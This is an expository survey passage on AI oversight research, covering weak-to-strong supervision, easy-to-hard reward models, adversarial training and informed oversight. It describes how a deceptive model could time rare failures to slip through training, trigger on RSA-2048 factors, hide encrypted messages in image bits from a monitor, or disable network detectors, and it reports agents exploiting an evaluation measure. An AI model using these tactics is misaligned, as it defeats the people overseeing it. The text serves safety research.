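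In a more extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the weak supervisor's label to every prompt, so that the strong model needed no skill to copy it. The average PGR on the language tasks fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence loss, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with it. Human mistakes may also be easier to copy than a small model's, because language models train on huge amounts of human text and learn to predict what people would say. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their main experiments may therefore be too optimistic.

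Later theoretical work supports some of these findings. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and concludes that the supervisor must be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. It also recommends against training the student for too long.

If the supervisor's confidence is informative, a designer could train only on its most confident labels. Burns and colleagues tried this, keeping the top 5% to 20% in each class. It helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that weakly supervised students in earlier studies still fell short of models trained on true labels. As an alternative, it proposes learning when to trust the weak supervisor. TraPO and CARE address a similar problem, but they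 have some true answers to learn from.

### Can a reward model trained on easy problems score hard ones?

If the overseer makes mistakes mostly on hard problems, the designer could train the model only on easy ones, where the labels are reliable. The model would then have to generalise from easy problems to hard ones, but would have no systematic errors to copy.

Hase and colleagues tested this on school and college science questions, general knowledge and math word problems. Their measure resembles PGR but uses the strong model with no labels as its baseline, which avoids the problem described above. With ten or fewer easy examples, Llama-2-70B achieved 70% to 100% of the improvement it got from hard examples. In one test, easy labels worked better than hard labels when 10% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones were wrong.

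The benefit was smaller when the difference in difficulty was larger. On college science questions, 8th-grade examples (ages 13 to 14) recovered 74% of the improvement, and 3rd-grade examples (ages 8 to 9) 57%.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on easy problems and used it to score answers to hard ones, whereas the models described above learned to answer questions directly. They treated MATH competition problems with official difficulty levels 1 to 3 as easy and those with levels 4 and 5 as hard. Their main type of reward model judged each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. The hope is that a step in a hard solution, such as rearranging an equation, will look much like a step in an easy one.

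Sun and colleagues used the reward model to choose among many answers. Weighting each vote by the reward model's score gave better results than majority voting, and the advantage was larger on hard problems than on easy ones. In programming, using a reward model trained only on introductory tasks to choose the best of 16 programs from a 34-billion-parameter model raised the success rate on interview-level tasks from 3.3% to 10.7%.

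Reinforcement learning against the reward model had less effect on the hard problems. The table shows accuracy for 7-billion-parameter models on MATH-500.

| Training | Easy problems | Hard problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating solutions to easy problems | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| Imitating solutions to all problems | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on easy problems with an answer key | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
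| Reinforcement learning on all problems, with the reward model scoring the hard ones | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

Sun and colleagues emphasise that the last model, which had no human supervision on hard problems, beat the previous best result with full supervision, which was 33.0%. But most of its improvement was on easy problems. Out of about 260 hard problems, it solved only three more than the model that imitated easy solutions. Another algorithm achieved the same scores when trained on easy problems alone, and did worse when also trained on hard ones. This is good evidence that the reward model can help select answers to hard problems, but much weaker evidence that it can be used to train a policy to solve them.

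Other results suggest that generalisation from easy to hard problems is more limited. Models that Burns and colleagues trained on easy chess puzzles improved on somewhat harder ones, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than models without this training. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found, across several model families and datasets, that generalisation was limited and became weaker as the difference in difficulty grew. It suggests that earlier studies, including those by Hase and Sun, may have overestimated the effect. The problems in a standard "hard" set may be too close in difficulty to the easy ones to test what happens when an overseer can no longer judge the work at all.

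### Getting labels from the model's own concepts

If the labels only need to indicate a concept that the model has already learned, the overseer's labels may be unnecessary. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that fit together according to a pretrained model, then trains the model on them.

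The score for a set of labels has two parts:

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - I$$

where $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ is its label, $I$ is the number of contradictions and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. The first part measures how well the model can predict each label from the others. Suppose there are four examples. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.9, the sum is about −0.42. If the labels follow no pattern that the model recognises and each has a probability of 0.5, it is about −2.77. The second part penalises contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both being marked correct. Without it, the search can label everything "true", which is easy to predict but useless.

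Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, which may already have a label, and gives it the label that the model considers most likely in view of the others.
3. It resolves any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the total score improves. Otherwise, it usually rejects the change, and does so more often as the search goes on.

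This method differs from the majority-vote rewards discussed earlier because its labels have to make sense together across many questions. It also fixes the labels before reinforcement learning begins, so the policy cannot change them by becoming more confident.

ICM reached 77.0% accuracy at judging solutions to mathematical word problems, compared with 78.1% for training on true labels. On TruthfulQA, a test based on common misconceptions, ICM reached 90.9% and training on true labels reached 92.0%. At choosing the more helpful and harmless of two answers, ICM reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for training on crowdworkers' labels.

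Wen and colleagues then trained a reward model for Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. They used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of answers by which was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained one assistant by reinforcement learning against this reward model and another against a reward model trained on high-quality human labels, each for 250,000 episodes. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

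This goes further than Burns and colleagues' reward-modelling test because it includes the reinforcement learning step. But the scores came from another reward model, which Anthropic used for Claude 4 Opus, so they would not reveal any errors it shared with the two reward models used in training. In a direct test of the Claude 4 Sonnet reward models, the one trained on human labels was more accurate on average. Its advantage was clearest on two difficult test sets, where it reached 66% while most of the others were close to guessing. ICM did better when there were only 512 human labels.

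ICM fails when the model can't infer from the task what the designer wants. Wen and colleagues tested it on pairs of poems in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They asked only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. Choosing the most coherent behaviour works when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that produces the right answers. The model still has to learn a user's unusual preference or a company's private policy from labels or instructions.

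### Do hidden labels flatter the methods?

All these experiments test models on questions for which people have reliable answers. The researchers hide the answers during training and use them afterwards to measure success. This may make the problem easier than it would be with questions that nobody can answer, because the model may have seen the answers, or similar human judgements, in its earlier training. Hase and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their results might not extend to unsolved scientific questions.

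Burns and colleagues reply that they need true labels to measure whether a method works, and they ran a separate experiment to test the effect of earlier exposure. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students used image models that had learned from unlabeled pictures. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, the best student 64.2%, and the same model trained on true labels 74.9%, which gives a PGR of about 0.42. So students can outperform their supervisor without having seen human labels for the task. However, the categories were visibly different everyday objects, which may be easier to learn than a concept such as whether a long plan is safe.

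Wen and colleagues give several arguments against contamination. Before training, Llama's accuracy was close to chance on two of their three main tasks, and Claude 4 Sonnet had not seen the data used to train the assistant. The first argument is fairly weak, since a model may have memorised useful facts but do badly until training teaches it to use them. Their best evidence comes from a task that people do poorly. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, human judges identified the man's post 60% of the time, while ICM reached about 80%, the same as training on the true labels. Human judges could not have supplied accurate labels for this task, but the model may have learned the pattern from other texts whose authors mentioned their gender.

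Hidden labels can also influence which methods researchers choose. Burns and colleagues checked their results against true labels many times while developing their methods, but held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks for later testing. The risk is greater when the search for methods is automated. In Anthropic's 2026 study *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent a week improving existing methods for training a small Qwen model with a weaker supervisor and reached a PGR of 0.23. Claude agents then reached 0.97 after 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

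The agents could repeatedly submit their methods to an evaluation server and get feedback, which would be impossible if nobody had the true labels. Anthropic reports that the agents also found unexpected ways to exploit the measure, and it considers the main bottleneck to be designing tests that agents cannot overfit. According to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production. A PGR of 0.97 on one pair of small models is therefore a poor guide to how well the method would work elsewhere.

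The test datasets may be unrealistically tidy as well. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) constructed datasets with three complications that the usual tests often lack: a feature more noticeable than truth, unequal numbers of true and false examples, and questions to which the model cannot give a well-defined answer. The first is a particular problem for ICM, since "the longer answer is better" can be as consistent and predictable as "the correct answer is better". The researchers tested unsupervised methods and training on easy problems. No method performed reliably well on any of the three complications, and combining the two approaches helped only partly.

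## Does training against an adversary remove rare failures and exploitable rewards?

The experiments so far mostly measure averages, such as the share of problems that a model solves. Averages are of little use for detecting a failure that almost never happens but would be unacceptable even once. One of Christiano's examples is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

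Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 in every episode, except that once in a million episodes it causes a disaster and earns 0. Its average reward is 0.999999. If its designers run 100,000 random tests, the chance that they see no disaster is $(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000}$, or about 90%. A harsher penalty would not change this, since training can only penalise a disaster that occurs. If people use the agent for ten million episodes, they should expect about ten disasters.

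Now suppose an adversary chooses the tests and can find situations in which the disaster is a thousand times more likely. About 3,000 tests then give a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster, because $0.999^{3000}$ is about 0.05. The agent can train on whatever the adversary finds. The benefit depends on how much more likely the disaster is in those situations. If it is only ten times more likely, the same chance of seeing one takes about 300,000 tests.

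### A game between the agent and an adversary

In his May 2016 blog post *Learning with catastrophes*, Christiano separates catastrophes from ordinary reward. The agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 for each episode, while a separate oracle judges whether the transcript is catastrophic. The oracle can also judge imaginary transcripts, so training can begin before the agent acts in the real world. Once the agent is at work, there is no time to consult the oracle about each action, so an algorithm is scored on both its probability of causing a catastrophe and its total reward if it doesn't cause one.

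The judge should call a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible. The first condition matters because Christiano assumes that some policy can avoid catastrophe whatever happens. A reader of the post pointed out that this is false if the judge looks only at outcomes. A falling tree could kill the pedestrian whatever the car does.

With unlimited access to the judge, the problem would be easy in principle. Before each episode, the designer would run the agent in every possible environment, add any catastrophic transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, and start again. A competent learner would eventually stop causing catastrophes. But even 20 observations with ten possible values each can form $10^{20}$ sequences, which would take about 3,000 years to check at a billion per second.

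Christiano therefore replaces the exhaustive search with an adversary, B, that plays the part of the environment against the agent, A. Their game has a minimax objective:

$$\min_A \max_B \; P(\text{the transcript is catastrophic})$$

The adversary, B, chooses observations to maximize the probability of a catastrophe, and the agent, A, chooses actions to minimize that worst-case probability. If B causes a catastrophe, A trains on the transcript with a reward of −1 and B with a reward of +1. If B fails, B gets −1. A real episode begins only after B has failed in a set number of games in a row. The ordinary reward still matters, because an agent that did nothing might win every game.

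B acts as a red team, a group that attacks its own organisation's systems to find their weaknesses, but it does not decide whether an attack has succeeded. A person can do that for weak systems, but a powerful agent might do something catastrophic that looks harmless. Christiano proposes a judge made up of people and AI systems that is more competent than the agent and has access to what the agent knew. Adversarial training depends on such a judge, which has to be developed separately.

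Christiano did not think the method could work on its own. In 2018 he gave an example in which the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds to find. The 20th takes 12 days and the 30th takes 34 years, but a million copies of the agent in everyday use could run into the 30th in about 18 minutes. The adversary therefore has to find every serious failure, because any it misses could still occur in use. He considered worst-case performance one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with current machine-learning methods might be impossible.

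Verification would avoid this problem by proving that no input leads to bad behaviour. But a proof needs a precise definition of bad behaviour, and nobody can write one for most of the catastrophes that matter. The worst case may also need less attention than Christiano gives it. Another reader argued that an agent that wanted to remain under human control would know enough to avoid catastrophes in practice, even if it wasn't very capable. We would then have to make sure that the agent does want this.

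### Failures that an adversary cannot trigger

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, examined the hardest cases in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, based on work he did at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance. One is a model that fails at random, whatever its input. An adversary can't make such a failure more likely, so only the number of tests matters. Suppose a model has behaved well in all $m$ training episodes, every episode carries the same unknown risk, and the designer initially considered every level of risk equally likely. The probability of at least one failure in the next $n$ episodes is then

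$$\frac{n}{m+n+1}$$

After a million episodes without a failure, the risk of at least one failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 episodes, 50% over the next million, and 99% over the next 100 million. To keep this risk low, developers would need to train a model for far longer than people use it, which is rarely realistic.

A deceptive model, one that behaves well in training so that it can pursue another goal later, could avoid detection by failing very rarely. If it expects a million episodes in training and 100 million in use, its best strategy is to fail at random about once in 22 million episodes. This would give it a 95% chance of getting through training unnoticed and then failing at least once in use.

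The other hard case is a model that fails only when its input contains a particular signal. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody has published. A model could behave well until its input contains those two primes, and badly from then on. The model can check a proposed pair by multiplying the two numbers, but the adversary would have to find them, so even an adversary that understood the model perfectly could not write the input that triggers the failure. The model might eventually receive that input if somebody factors RSA-2048.

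The example is artificial, but many ordinary signals have the same property. A model might look for evidence that the date is later than anything in its training data, such as detailed news from the following year. An adversary can invent such news, but a capable model may be able to tell that it is fake.

Relaxed adversarial training, which Christiano proposed as a reply, lets the adversary describe a dangerous input instead of producing it. "The input contains the factors of RSA-2048" would be enough. The overseer then estimates how the model would behave on inputs that fit the description. In Hubinger's version, the penalty for the model is roughly

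$$\max_{\alpha} \; P(\alpha) \times P(\text{bad behaviour} \mid \alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is a description and $P(\alpha)$ is the probability that an input in real use will fit it. If one input in a million will contain the factors and the model would misbehave on half of those, the product is one in two million. The first term also discounts descriptions that would be unfair to the model. "An input that makes the model do something terrible" describes bad behaviour by definition, but a safe model will almost never receive one.

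The second term is now the difficult one, because the overseer has to estimate how the model would behave on an input that nobody can show it. This probably means inspecting the model's internal state, with tools that work even on a model that may be trying to mislead them. In Christiano's scheme the overseer consists of many calls to the model, so a bad model would be helping to check its own behaviour. Hubinger suggests using an older version that the designers trust instead. If the overseer finds a problem, it can search the saved versions for the point where the problem began, and training can restart from just before it. A binary search would find that point among 1,000 versions in about ten checks.

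A simpler relaxation lets the adversary alter the model's internal state. It could then switch on the "factors found" branch without finding the factors. But even a good model must represent some bad behaviour, for example to predict what a hostile opponent will do, and the adversary might cause a false alarm by activating that representation. The trigger could also be spread across so many parts of a model that no small change would activate it.

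The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* aims to estimate how often a model would trigger a catastrophe detector on a given distribution of inputs. It assumes that the detector is available during training but too resource-intensive to run on every output afterwards. Like the relaxed method, this approach could measure a risk without anyone producing an example of it.

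### Experiments on games and stories

Early experiments used much simpler failures. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to train agents on three Atari games without a single catastrophe. They chose the catastrophes themselves, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame and replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones. The agent received a penalty each time. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the rest of training.

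Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker even stopped an agent that had trained to seek out the catastrophe. In Road Runner, the catastrophe was dying on the first level, which could happen in many ways. Deaths fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

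For comparison, other agents received a large penalty for causing a catastrophe, but nothing blocked them from causing one. They caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but never stopped completely. In Pong, the penalty was greater than anything the agent could earn afterwards, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The agent kept forgetting this and had to cause more catastrophes to relearn it. An adversary may therefore have to keep presenting old failures after the agent has learned to avoid them, as well as finding new ones.

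The Road Runner agent also sometimes found situations that fooled the Blocker, although it was only trying to score points and nobody had trained it to act as an adversary. Human labour was a second problem, because Saunders and colleagues estimated that some other Atari games would need years of it.

Finding failures is also difficult because a good agent fails too rarely for a search to learn much from its failures. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind instead learned from weaker versions of the agent, which failed more often. On simulated driving and humanoid control, this found failures in minutes or hours, while random testing took days. The approach relies on the assumption that weak and strong agents fail in similar situations, which may not hold for failures that only a capable agent could produce.

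Ziegler and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test of adversarial training for reliability in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They wanted a system that continues a story without injuring any characters. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A classifier rejected any continuation that seemed to introduce a new injury, and the model tried again until one passed. They used injuries to stand in for catastrophes because people can recognise injuries but can't define them in code.

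The adversaries were mostly people. Contractors wrote stories containing injuries that the classifier would miss, and they could see its score change as they edited. GPT-3 generated variations of successful attacks, which people could check in much less time than it took to write new ones. The researchers also built a tool to help contractors find attacks. They trained the classifier on the failures from all of these methods.

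After this training, contractors with the tool took 26 minutes to find a new failure instead of 13, and those without it took 44 minutes instead of 20. The classifier was no worse on ordinary stories, and the filter could be very strict with little effect on writing quality. But this is a small improvement for a failure that must never happen, since a contractor with the tool could still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day, down from 37.

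Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" in an interview with Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. His group at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had hoped to make failures many times rarer, but adversarial training brought no measurable improvement on ordinary inputs. He also thought it had probably done little against kinds of attack left out of the training. The strict filter had already made failures on ordinary inputs so rare that further improvement would have been hard to detect, which may partly explain why none was measured.

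He loosely relates the two tests to the two ways a deceptive model could fail. Ordinary inputs test for random failures, and attacks test for failures that depend on an unusual situation. Neither test covers a model that steers events towards a situation nobody has tested, although Ziegler would count the steering itself as unacceptable behaviour that the overseer should catch.

The classifier's errors on the stories are weak evidence about deliberate deception, since they were just mistakes. In 2024, researchers who had trained hidden behaviour into language models found that safety training, including adversarial training, could leave it in place.

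### Searching for answers that fool a reward model

An adversary can also attack the reward instead of the agent, by looking for answers that get high scores they don't deserve. Making the reward robust seems more urgent than making the agent robust, because policy training will find many of these answers anyway. The reward doesn't have to be as robust, though, since a reward model can make a few mistakes in training without causing a disaster. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) argues that every current machine-learning system is open to adversarial attack, and that this is a serious problem for proposals that rely on one model to train another.

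Amodei and colleagues suggested adversarial training for reward models in 2016, with people labelling the answers on which the model was wrong. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, avoid most of that labelling by using a second reward model to cast doubt on the first. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write answers that the target model likes and the second model does not. The adversary's reward is

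$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T \\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $R_1$ is the score from the target, $R_2$ is the score from the second model, and $T$ is the average score that the target gives to ordinary answers to the same prompt. The constant $C$ is large enough that an answer the target dislikes always earns less than one it likes.

Both scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose $\lambda=10$ and $T=0$. An answer that both models score at 1 earns the adversary $1-10$, or −9. An answer that the target scores at 0.5 and the second model at −2 earns $0.5+20$, or 20.5. The large $\lambda$ matters because rewarding disagreement alone could produce answers that both models score highly, but one scores higher than the other.

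The full loop works as follows:

1. The adversary trains by reinforcement learning on this reward, and the method saves its answers.
2. A filter keeps answers that the target scores above $T$ and on which the two models disagree far more than they do on ordinary answers.
3. The method pairs each one with an ordinary answer that the target scored above average, and labels the ordinary answer as better.
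4. It adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the human comparisons and trains a new reward model from scratch.
5. A new adversary attacks the new model. After two rounds, the attacks stopped working.

The pseudo-labels in the third step can be wrong. Bukharin and colleagues tested the assumption behind them by treating the scores of a "gold" reward model as the true scores, as Gao and colleagues had done. The correlation between the gold score and disagreement between the two reward models was −0.05 on ordinary answers and −0.70 on the adversary's answers. Extreme disagreement is therefore a fairly good sign of a bad answer, but disagreement is of little use for judging ordinary answers. This suggests that subtracting disagreement from the reward throughout policy training, a common alternative, would mostly add noise.

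In the test with a gold model, the attack succeeded on all 128 prompts, each time producing an answer that the target scored above average and the gold model placed among the worst. Training a policy for three times the best number of steps, which would normally cause over-optimisation, produced such an answer for only 1.3% of prompts. Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading reward models and asked people to compare about 50 pairs of answers for each method. The table gives the share of pairs in which the reward model preferred the answer that people considered worse.

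| Reward model | Adv-RM | Ordinary over-optimisation | Answers that the reward model overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of long text |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 18% | Text without punctuation |

These reward models were some of the best on a standard benchmark, which is another reason not to rely on accuracy on fixed pairs. Larger size gave little protection. The tricks also differed between models and rarely transferred, so a designer can't repair every reward model with one list of bad answers. Language models judged the attacks less reliably than people did. Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, possibly because some of them fooled it too.

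### Does policy training improve?

Bukharin and colleagues used the hardened reward models to train policies with 8 billion parameters. In the test with human comparisons, the policy continued to improve on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. It was also more stable than a policy whose reward model was trained to treat random answers to other prompts as bad. So the adversary's choice of examples seems to matter, not just the presence of obviously bad answers.

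In the test with a gold model, adversarial training only slightly raised the best score a policy reached. The main benefit was that policies deteriorated less after their peak, which matters to a designer who has no true scores for deciding when to stop. It used about three times as much computing, 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. More attacks did not help, and policies did worse when the reward model trained on many more than 1,000 pairs, perhaps because the adversary's answers were too similar to each other.

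The attacks can also stop working while serious errors remain. Like queries chosen by disagreement, Adv-RM misses errors that its reward models share, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose both models overrate long answers and give a padded answer a score of 2. The adversary's reward for that answer is $2-20$, or −18, so it learns to avoid padded answers, even though they would expose the problem. In the test with a gold model, the two reward models were trained on the same comparisons in a different order, so they probably shared most biases in the labels.

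Adv-RM can also make the opposite mistake and label an unusual but excellent answer as worse than an ordinary one, if the second model wrongly gives it a low score. The human judges confirmed about four-fifths of the attacks on the two Nemotron models. Some of the remaining fifth may have been ties, but training on the others would push the reward model toward conventional answers instead of making it more accurate.

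A second model trained on independent labels would share fewer errors with the target. A person could also check some of the adversary's answers and some high-scoring answers on which the models agree.

### Attacking one step at a time

Where reference solutions exist, they can replace the second reward model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) applies this to reward models that judge each step of a solution, like those that Sun and colleagues trained on easy problems. A generator takes a correct step from a worked solution and tries to change it into a wrong step that the reward model accepts. The generator receives 1 if it succeeds, 0 if the reward model catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. The reward model receives 1 for judging the step correctly and −1 for judging it incorrectly.

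A program decides whether the altered step is correct by comparing its words, numbers and order of operations with the reference. Half of the reward model's training data is correct steps, and the other half is errors from current and earlier versions of the generator. The earlier errors are meant to prevent the kind of forgetting that Saunders and colleagues saw in Pong.

Juneja and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium, a point at which neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone. They also prove that suitable training converges to it when added penalties keep both players close to their starting models. Both proofs apply to an idealised version of the game, and the researchers do not claim that their neural networks find the equilibrium. Even at equilibrium, the reward model could still make mistakes if no other strategy would do better against that generator.

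In the experiments, the reward model guided larger language models by choosing among up to five candidates for each solution step. Juneja and colleagues report an average gain of 3.4 points over the strongest competing reward model. This may be too high, because one of the competitor's reported averages is 72.6%, while its individual scores average about 80%. Simple averages over the five mathematics benchmarks give gains of 1.8 to 2.9 points for the four models tested. There was no gain on MATH-500, which resembles the training problems, but OlympiadBench scores rose by 3.7 to 6.4 points. This fits the idea that an adversary helps most with unfamiliar errors.

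Choosing among five candidates puts much less optimization pressure on a reward model than policy training does. The generator starts from a correct solution and changes one step, while a policy can write a whole solution in a strange style. Because the program compares steps with one reference, it may mark a valid alternative as an error and train the reward model to reject it.

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, do without an adversary to get more reliable labels. They start from a chain of symbolic reasoning that a program has verified, insert an error at one step, and recalculate everything after it. If a correct chain adds 3 and 4 to get 7 and then doubles it to get 14, the altered chain might get 8 and then 16. The doubling is right, so the reward model has to learn that the addition was the first mistake. A program checks that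 the altered step does not follow from the earlier ones, and the method then translates the chain into ordinary language.

Reward models trained on these examples were better at choosing the best of eight answers to logic problems, and there was preliminary evidence of some benefit in mathematics. The errors come from templates, so they don't become harder as the reward model improves. A policy could also still discover an error that no template covers. An adversary could search for such errors, but where no program can confirm what it finds, the overseer has to be able to tell which answers actually fooled the reward model.

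## Why can a smarter overseer still be misled, and do trained explanations help?

An overseer can be smarter than an agent and still fail to notice that the agent's work is bad. In Christiano's example, an agent asked to draw an original picture instead copies an existing one and makes a few changes. To rule out copying, the overseer has to compare the result with every picture the agent might have used. If there are ten million of these, and the overseer makes 1,000 comparisons in the time the agent takes to copy one picture, the check still takes 10,000 times as long as the copying.

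*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, illustrates the same problem with a plagiarised novel. A system could copy a book using a simple rewriting rule that defeats a text search, though a person with both books side by side would easily see the resemblance. An overseer smarter than that person could still miss it if the overseer didn't know which book to compare.

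Christiano named this the informed oversight problem in 2016. An agent takes an action, and a more capable overseer gives the agent a reward. The problem is to design the overseer so that the agent gets the most reward by acting well. The overseer may use any information it can get about how the agent chose its action.

A smarter overseer can still be misled because it may not know how the agent arrived at its action. The agent also chooses which action the overseer has to judge. Even if the overseer knew far more about composition, colour and anatomy, training would still favour copying if copies scored higher than the agent's own drawings.

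### A puzzle with an oracle

In computer science, an oracle is a black box that anyone can query but nobody can look inside. Suppose an oracle maps each 100-bit input to a fixed 300-bit string that was chosen at random. The agent must produce a random 300-bit string by flipping coins, and the only thing it must not do is take the string from the oracle. A cheating agent picks an input $s$, queries the oracle once and outputs the result, $O(s)$.

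The overseer sees 300 random-looking bits in either case. It can test any candidate for $s$ with one query, but there are $2^{100}$ candidates, and trying them all at a billion queries per second would take about 40 trillion years. An overseer a million times faster would still need 40 million years. Whether the agent cheated still has a definite answer, because coin flips would match one of the oracle's strings with probability at most $2^{-200}$. If the agent revealed $s$, the overseer could confirm the cheating with a single query, so it lacks only those 100 bits of information.

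Taylor and colleagues describe a version in which the cheating could do harm. One system generates pictures of cats, and a second must make sure the first isn't sending messages to a third. The first system encrypts a message with the third system's public key and hides it in the image's lowest-order bits, which would otherwise be random. Without the private key, the second system has no effective way to tell the message from noise, even if it is more intelligent than the first.

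### Why not reject what the overseer doesn't understand?

Wei Dai asked Christiano for an example with higher stakes than original art, and Christiano described an agent that defends a computer network and earns a high reward when its owner concludes that no attack took place. The agent looks for actions that lead to this conclusion, such as disabling whatever would have revealed an attack. The overseer may see every bit that crosses the network and still not recognise what the agent is doing. Training has given the agent a lot of knowledge about networks, and nobody knows how to guarantee that an overseer could extract the same knowledge from the same data.

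Dai then asked why the overseer couldn't give a low score to any action whose rationale it didn't understand. This would limit the agent to what the overseer can follow, but amplification could raise that limit later. Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to find. (Aspirin, for example, was sold for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.) An agent under Dai's rule could never use such actions. By the time an amplified overseer understood them, a more capable agent would have found others that the overseer didn't understand. Developers who followed the rule would have less useful agents than those who didn't.

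If the overseer instead approves an action because it has worked before, the original problem returns, because the agent may know that the action only seemed to work. For example, a network can have a perfect record because its detector is disabled. Christiano also doubted that "only accept what you understand" is a clear rule, since any real action has many consequences that the overseer understands and many that it doesn't.

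Dai pointed out that people take the same risk in their own decisions. An administrator who tries several defences and keeps the one followed by the fewest alarms may have chosen one that silences the alarm. Christiano agreed that reasoning from past success can be risky even without an agent trying to earn a reward. But the risk grows with the number of defences tried. An administrator might try a dozen, while reinforcement learning can try millions and reinforce whichever scores best.

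### Paying the agent to tell the truth

If detection is unlikely, the designer could make the penalty larger. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes finding a check that detects a forbidden action with at least some small probability, and making the penalty inversely proportional to that probability. Suppose the overseer compares each drawing with 1,000 pictures chosen at random from the ten million. It catches a copy with probability 1 in 10,000. If an undetected copy earns a reward of 1 and a detected one earns −20,000, copying earns an average of $0.9999 - 2$, or about −1.

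This makes copying a bad strategy in theory, but the agent has to learn that from experience. It would make an average of 10,000 copies before the first penalty, earning a reward of 1 for each unpenalized copy. If the check also wrongly flagged one original picture in 10,000, an honest agent would do just as badly. In the oracle puzzle, testing one random input would require a penalty of more than $10^{30}$.

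The other remedy is to give the overseer the missing information. The overseer could read the agent's computation directly, or the designer could train the agent to explain its actions. Christiano suggested that the agent output a report along with each action. Taylor and colleagues suggest that if the agent writes a story, the report could list the works that the story refers to or copies from.

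An honest report can lower the score of the action it describes. Suppose the overseer scores an original picture 1 and a copy 0.2. An agent that copies gets 0.2 if it admits copying and 1 if it denies it. A bonus for admitting it would have to be more than 0.8 to make honesty worthwhile, but then the agent would get more than 1 by copying and admitting it, so it would have no reason to draw anything original. The designer could give the same bonus for truthfully reporting that a picture is original, but this requires knowing whether the report is true, which the overseer couldn't determine in the first place.

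Taylor and colleagues also ask what a report should contain. A list of sources would expose plagiarism but not a hidden message, and even a list combined with a check for hidden messages would miss a problem nobody had thought of.

### Critics

A separate model could write the report. If its reward doesn't depend on the answer's score, pointing out a flaw doesn't reduce that reward. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) used human examples to train language models at OpenAI, teaching each model both to summarise what a text says about a given topic and to criticise such summaries. The researchers reasoned that any mistake a model "knew about" when summarising should also be one it knew about when writing critiques.

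Labellers who saw eight critiques from the model found about 50% more flaws than those who saw none, and took only slightly longer. They found something to criticise in 54% of the model's own summaries without help and 78% with it, though many of the additional flaws were minor. To test harder flaws, other labellers wrote misleading summaries, each with a flaw meant to be hard to spot. Labellers found the intended flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. Help did not seem to make them accept more false criticisms, since the people who wrote the misleading summaries considered 71% of the critiques made with help valid, compared with 73% of those made without it.

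Saunders and colleagues also compared the models' ability to detect flawed answers with their ability to explain the flaws. They found no clear sign that explanation was catching up with detection as models grew. This suggests that even large models have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques. For informed oversight, this gap may matter more than the improvement in the labellers' results, because the aim is to give the overseer everything relevant that the agent knows.

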